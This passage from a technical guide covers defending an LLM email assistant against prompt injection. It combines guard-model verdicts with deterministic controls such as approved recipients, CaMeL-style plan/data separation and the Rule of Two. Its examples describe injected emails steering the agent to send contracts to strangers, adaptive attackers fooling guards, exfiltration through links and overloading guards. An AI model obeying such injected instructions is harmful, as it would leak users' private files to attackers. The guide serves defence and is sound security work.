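The safest method is to fit a simple model, such as logistic regression, that predicts attacks from both guards' scores on labelled examples of the product's own traffic. Fitting the weights together partly accounts for errors the guards share, because a guard that mostly repeats the other will get little extra weight. The model is still only valid for attacks like those in the examples. An adaptive attacker can write an attack that gets the same scores as a harmless email, and the model will then give it a low probability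 of being an attack.

### Evidence from outside the guards

Some of the most useful evidence doesn't come from the wording of the text, so rewording an attack won't remove it.

The chance that content is an attack, before any guard model checks it, depends on its source. Suppose 1 in 100 emails from first-time senders is an attack, but only 1 in 100,000 from established suppliers. If Prompt Guard 2 flags an email, Meta's stated error rates imply that the chance of an attack is about 50% for the first group and 0.1% for the second. The mail system has to verify the source, since anybody can claim to be a supplier. Verification doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a real supplier's account.

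An account's history can reveal attack attempts that a single verdict misses. Meta suggests using Prompt Guard to identify bad actors and patterns of misuse as well as to block attacks. If each harmless message has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, an honest user has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of three or more flags in 20 messages. The chance is higher for someone who reuses a template that the guard tends to flag, and an attacker can escape their history by opening new accounts. Still, an adaptive attacker usually needs many attempts, so earlier flags should count against the sender even when the guard clears the latest message.

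The action the assistant tries to take may be the strongest signal. Suppose 80% of attacks on Maria's assistant lead it to try to send documents to an address the firm has never used, while only 0.5% of harmless emails do. Such an attempt then multiplies the odds of an attack by 160. If an adaptive attacker has cut the guard's recall to 5%, an email the guard clears has about a 1 in 1,040 chance of being an attack. If that email then leads the assistant to try to send contracts to an unknown address, the chance rises to about 13%. These figures are invented, but the firm could estimate the rate for harmless emails from its own mail logs.

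## How to join verdicts to deterministic controls

In the last example, an email that the guard had cleared led Maria's assistant to try to send contracts to an unknown address. The chance of an attack was then about 13%. The firm doesn't need that estimate to stop the message, because its approved list blocks unknown addresses whatever the verdict. The guard is still useful for the many actions the list allows. To combine the guard and the list safely, a developer should let a verdict add restrictions but never grant permissions.

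Let R be the set of actions that the rules allow, and G(v) the set that the developer allows after verdict v. The assistant can take only actions that are in both sets,

R ∩ G(v).

An attacker who controls v may enlarge G(v), but never beyond R, which is what the assistant could do with no guard. So even if an attacker fools the guard, the firm is no more exposed than it would be without one.

Developers can break this rule without noticing. Suppose Maria has to confirm every attachment, and the developer lets attachments with a "clear" verdict skip the confirmation to save her time. If an adaptive attacker has cut the guard's recall to 5%, then 95 of 100 attacks skip the confirmation they would have faced without a guard. The same thing happens more slowly when a firm installs a guard and later relaxes its rules because the guard seems to work.

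A simple test is to imagine that the guard clears everything, and ask whether the firm could accept the damage an attacker might then do. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, the NCSC guidance of December 2025, David C advises that a language model may not suit a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI likewise tells companies that their authorisation and policy controls must keep working when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

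The rule limits what the assistant may do, but wrongly flagging an email can still cause harm. For example, it could hide a supplier's warning that someone has stolen the company's bank details. The software should therefore hold flagged emails for Maria instead of deleting them.

### What each control stops

| Control | Effect on Maria's assistant | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege for tools | It has no tool for deleting mail or changing forwarding settings | Misuse of the tools it does have |
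| Approved recipients and domains | It can't send anything to the stranger's address | The wrong file goes to an approved supplier |
| Typed arguments | An invoice-number field accepts only digits, so it can't carry a paragraph | The number is wrong |
| Tracking of untrusted data | An address copied from an email can't become a recipient | Misleading text in a permitted reply |
| Sandboxing | Code from an attachment runs without network access or company files | The code returns a false result |
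| Spending and rate limits | It can send at most 20 emails an hour | Damage within the limit |
| Human confirmation | Maria checks the recipient and file | She misses the problem |

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends never giving an agent more access than its user has, and usually giving it much less. It also suggests replacing general-purpose commands with narrow tools. For example, an assistant that needs to find files should get a tool that only searches, because the standard search command on many systems can also run programs.

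Types can restrict where a value comes from as well as its format. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes an agent that compiles bibliographies. The function that writes to the bibliography file accepts only a special type of record, which the agent can obtain only from a trusted database. In 100 tasks, none of the agent's 925 citations had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. The type doesn't ensure that a citation is relevant.

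*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, distinguishes policies on individual actions from information-flow control, which tracks where data goes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests a simple form of tracking that blocks outgoing email once both untrusted content and sensitive data have entered the agent's context. None of five attacks succeeded, and the agent completed its harmless task all five times. Five attempts are too few to rule out an attack success rate as high as 45%, but for a fixed rule, the sample size matters less than whether the rule covers every route out of the system. This rule would be too restrictive for Maria, because her assistant handles strangers' emails and private files every morning and could never reply to anyone.

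### Rules about actions and rules about wording

A program that searches for suspicious phrases is also deterministic, but attackers can get past it by rewording, as they did with Kanwat's pattern filter. For this reason, David C advises caution with lists of known bad content. The approved list of recipients instead checks the address that the mail server will actually use, so the email's wording doesn't affect the check.

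Rules meant to restrict what computer commands do often only match their text. Some programming assistants, for example, compare each command with a list of forbidden patterns before running it. Zhou and colleagues cite a March 2026 error in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, that let forbidden commands through because the software checked only part of a longer command. They prefer to enforce the limit when a program opens a file. Their code finds the file's real location and refuses anything outside the permitted folder, however the agent phrased the command.

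Text matching is safer when it selects from permitted actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a furniture shop's chatbot that compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. A customer might trick the comparison, but the chatbot would still carry out only an approved request.

### How CaMeL separates plans from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, applies several of these controls to an entire agent. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose Maria asks her assistant to send the delivery schedule to the address in Bob's latest email.

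1. A "privileged" language model receives Maria's request, but none of her mail. It writes a short program that fetches Bob's email, extracts an address and sends the schedule there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It calls the mail tool and stores the email in a variable that the privileged model can't inspect.
3. The program passes the email to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. This model extracts the address, and the interpreter stores it in another variable.
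4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

If Bob's email contains an injected request for contracts, the quarantined model may follow it but can only return a value. The program has no step that fetches contracts, and the email can't add one.

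The quarantined model could still return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the program would then send the schedule to the attacker unless the policy stopped it. The policy can deny the call because the address came from an untrusted email, or because the new recipient isn't allowed to read the schedule. Neither check depends on recognising an attack, so a developer can add a guard's flag to the policy as one more reason to deny a call.

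### What CaMeL costs

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL, in its original tests on AgentDojo, stopped nearly all attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests, some by teams that included CaMeL researchers, confirm the security benefit, but some found a much larger drop in completed tasks.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and tested five protected models, with 949 attacks on each. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The remaining attacks succeeded because CaMeL's guarantee for one agent doesn't automatically extend to the agents it works with. An extended version of CaMeL stopped them all. The researchers had switched off CaMeL's policies, so these results come only from separating plans from data.

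On AssetOpsBench, a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points compared with undefended agents. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. More capable models seem better at planning without first inspecting the data, so this loss may continue to shrink.

Zhou and colleagues measured how policies affect task completion on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, which involve workplace messages and web pages. They compared CaMeL with their own system, ELBA, which checks the types in each program before running it. Unlike CaMeL, ELBA lets an agent inspect data and then write further programs under the same restrictions. The table shows how many of the 21 tasks each system completed with no attack.

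| Protected model | CaMeL, policies off | CaMeL, policies on | ELBA, policies off | ELBA, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 15 | 5 | 18 | 10 |
| Opus 4.8 | 16 | 6 | 16 | 9 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| Sonnet 5 | 13 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

CaMeL completed about two thirds fewer tasks with policies than without them, and ELBA about two fifths fewer. The study has no undefended agent for comparison, and with only 21 tasks, a difference of one or two tasks means little. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL.

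Both systems resisted all the standard attacks even with these policies off, so those attacks couldn't show whether the policies helped. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a complete failure of ELBA's models. Whenever an injection reached one of the agents that process data, the software replaced that agent's instructions with the attacker's. Between 16% and 42% of attacks succeeded with policies off, depending on the model, and none of the 735 attacks on each model succeeded with policies on. A developer can test rules the same way, without finding an attack that fools the guard or the protected model.

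Agents that operate a computer through its screen also lose a lot of performance when they have to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports that such agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Their plans needed an average of 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for screens it couldn't inspect. Policies are also harder to write for these agents because the effect of a click, unlike that of "send an email", depends on what is on the screen. A malicious page can exploit this to steer the agent towards a harmful option within its approved plan.

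Guards can also stop an agent from completing ordinary tasks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that an agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%, while attacks generated by the benchmark still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The CaMeL tests used different tasks, so the losses aren't directly comparable, but developers shouldn't assume that a guard will reduce task completion less than deterministic controls would.

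Nikolaou and colleagues reduce wasted work by checking CaMeL's plans before running them. For example, their software can confirm that every path through a plan includes approval before a sensitive action. If one doesn't, the planner receives a counterexample and can repair the plan. The check simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

*Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests another approach, where the software fixes a policy before the agent processes any injected text. An adaptive attacker who knew about the defence never succeeded in any of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The agents completed somewhat fewer banking tasks, but about as many or more in the other groups. But the test used "oracle" policies, presumably chosen with knowledge of what each task required, and a firm may struggle to write equally good ones.

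### Simpler rules for designers

Most developers won't build an interpreter like CaMeL's, but they can follow the same principle in simpler ways. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put it this way: once an agent has processed untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six design patterns:

| Pattern | How it works |
|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results |
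| Plan then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before processing untrusted data |
| Map-reduce | Separate models process each document and return only restricted answers, such as yes or no |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles untrusted results only by reference |
| Code then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose |

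For an email assistant, they expect planning in advance to have little downside, because the choice of actions should rarely depend on what an email says. But an injection can still change the contents of those actions, such as the text of a reply, or the recipient if the assistant takes the address from an email. They recommend combining several patterns.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply. Until researchers can reliably detect injections, an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these properties in one session:

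- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

Maria's assistant has all three properties, since it reads untrusted mail, has access to private data and can send messages. Her employer could remove the untrusted input by letting the assistant process only mail from trusted senders, or it could remove the access to private data. It could also restrict what the assistant sends by limiting recipients or having Maria approve each message. Meta allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session, as long as no attack can complete the chain from untrusted input to private data to an outside action.

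The Rule of Two is more permissive than the principle behind the design patterns. It lets an agent with no private data browse untrusted pages and submit forms, so a malicious page could still make the agent send spam. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover spam or an agent's ordinary mistakes. Meta also plans to research whether oversight agents and LlamaFirewall could eventually provide the approval that a person gives now. If they did, a verdict could grant a permission, and the system's security would again depend on a model that attackers can fool.

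David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. He recommends an idea from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. Maria's assistant should therefore be unable to open or send contracts while it processes a stranger's email. If the email comes from a supplier, the assistant could use the files that supplier is entitled to read.

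### An assistant that reads and sends mail

A developer could build Maria's assistant on that idea. Her request to answer suppliers determines the plan, and ordinary code goes through the emails one at a time. For each email, the code starts a fresh session with a model that has no tools. The model receives only that email conversation and any files the sender is allowed to read, and returns a summary and a draft reply. The code itself addresses the reply to the verified sender. It displays summaries as plain text without links or images, since EchoLeak showed that links and images can carry data out.

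A guard checks each email first. The developer sets two thresholds, so that scores between them count as uncertain.

| Verdict | Summarise the email | Reply to a known contact | Send a file outside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Summarise it | Send a text-only reply | Ask Maria, if the recipient is on the approved list |
| Uncertain | Summarise it with a warning | Save a draft for Maria | Refuse until someone has reviewed the email |
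| Flag | Leave it for Maria to read | Leave the reply to Maria | Refuse |
| No answer | Retry, then leave it for Maria to read | Leave the reply to Maria | Refuse |

The "clear" row permits only what the firm would allow with no guard, and no other row permits more. A short automated test can check this whenever someone changes the table. Maria can still send a file herself from her ordinary mail program.

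Maria can reduce the risk further by making specific requests. In *AutoDojo*, attacks on an undefended agent doing banking tasks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most to the agent, but 13.9% of the time when the user fully specified the request.

### When the guard is wrong

Suppose the guard wrongly clears the stranger's request for contracts. The model that summarises the email has neither the contracts nor a tool to fetch them. The stranger isn't a known contact, so the assistant doesn't reply, and the approved list blocks the stranger's address. The stranger may still be able to distort the summary Maria reads, as they could with no guard.

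The attack is more dangerous if the attacker has taken over a real supplier's mailbox. The assistant will reply to the attacker, but can reveal only information the supplier was already entitled to. If the attacker asks for a contract, Maria gets a request to confirm the attachment. She may well approve it, because the address really is the supplier's. A correct flag from the guard would have stopped both the reply and the attachment, so here the guard adds protection that the rules can't.

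If the guard wrongly flags a supplier's email, Maria has to read and answer it herself. If she receives 60 harmless emails a day and the guard flags 1% of them, this happens about three times a week. The other emails go through as usual. If a single flag stopped the whole morning's job, the assistant would fail on about 45% of days, assuming independent errors.

### When there is no usable verdict

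A guard will sometimes time out, return something other than a verdict, or receive more text than it can process. If the software treats these failures as clearances, an attacker can get past the guard by causing one. The "no answer" row prevents this by treating such failures much like flags.

If the guard is down for all mail, this row would stop the assistant from working, so a developer may want to relax it. Applying the "uncertain" row instead would keep summaries and drafts available. If the developer applied the "clear" row, an attacker could remove the guard's extra restrictions by overloading it.

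An attacker can easily cause delays by sending long emails. An email of 100,000 tokens fills 196 of Prompt Guard 2's windows. At Meta's figure of 92.4 milliseconds per window, checking them one after another takes about 18 seconds. The software can limit the length of emails and the number it accepts from each sender. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) includes rate limits among its design patterns for agents, along with circuit breakers, which temporarily stop calls to a failing service.

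If an email exceeds the length limit, the software should hold it for Maria rather than truncate it, because the removed part may contain the attack. The guard and the assistant must receive exactly the same text. If the software stores a fingerprint of the text with the guard's verdict, it can require a new check when someone later edits the document.

Young found that some guards answer conversationally instead of giving a verdict, so the software should accept only the exact labels it expects. A program that searches the response for "safe" will also match "unsafe".

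An update can change a guard's scores, so an old threshold may no longer give the same error rates. The developer should pin the guard's version and test any new version on the firm's harmless mail and on known attacks before switching. If another company hosts the guard, running the same test texts every day can detect unannounced changes. Because the guard's verdicts can only add restrictions, a faulty update can at worst block legitimate work or remove the guard's extra protection.

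David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its tool calls. Attackers usually have to refine their attempts, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack early. The log should also record the guard's verdict, score, threshold and version, and whether a rule blocked the action. The log will contain private mail and text written by attackers, so the firm should limit access to it and treat it as untrusted content if a model summarises it.

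An attacker can also trigger false alarms deliberately, for example by putting text that the guard is sure to flag into a group conversation, so that every supplier's reply quoting it gets flagged. Maria should be able to release one of these emails for the assistant to summarize without also allowing it to send anything in response. The software should count flags against the person who wrote the text, or a stranger could get Maria's account suspended by emailing her. Alerting an operator when one conversation produces many flags would help end the disruption sooner.

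### Approving by habit

Confirmation protects Maria only if she pays attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and that even an attentive person can miss data hidden in a draft. Meta also lists blind confirmation among the ways its Rule of Two can fail. If Maria confirms 20 actions a day and 1 in 1,000 is an attack, she will see about one attack every 50 working days, after approving nearly a thousand harmless requests.

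Better rules can reduce the number of confirmations. Zhou and colleagues cite research on using deterministic rules to approve actions certain to comply with a policy, so that people review only the rest. In Maria's case, the software could send a supplier its own price list without her confirmation, but still require it for contracts.

The confirmation screen should display the real address and file name, taken from the code that will send them. An explanation from the assistant is less reliable, because an injection may have influenced it. The screen also shouldn't show Maria that the guard cleared the email. If that makes her approve more readily, the verdict functions as permission in practice. A warning after an uncertain verdict is safe to include, because it makes her less ready to approve.

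### Harmful answers

Rules about recipients and files do little when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, because the answer itself causes the harm. No exact rule separates dangerous chemistry from ordinary teaching, so the company has to rely more on the guard, and the guard's bypass rate under adaptive attack matters more. The guard's approval of a request should never switch off the protected model's own safety training. The company can also limit repeated attempts and reserve sensitive features for customers whose identity it has checked.

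Developers can sometimes narrow a product until an exact rule becomes possible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. In one design, the model only selects passages from the official leaflet, and the software displays them word for word. This design can't work for a general-purpose chatbot, but it ensures that no jailbreak can make the medicine chatbot display invented medical advice. A user might still manipulate the model into leaving out a relevant warning.

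### Mistakes in the rules

People can also make mistakes when writing rules, and an attacker who finds a gap may be able to use it every time. EchoLeak got past two such rules. Forbidding every action by default and permitting only those the assistant needs makes gaps less likely, because a forgotten case blocks work instead of exposing data. Short rules about a few clearly defined actions are also easier to review than long lists of patterns.

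Rules are easier to repair than guard models. If the approved list lets through an address it should have refused, the developer can correct the code, repeat the attempt and confirm that it now fails. An attacker can't get around the fix by rewording the email. But a guard model retrained on an email it missed may still miss other wordings of it.
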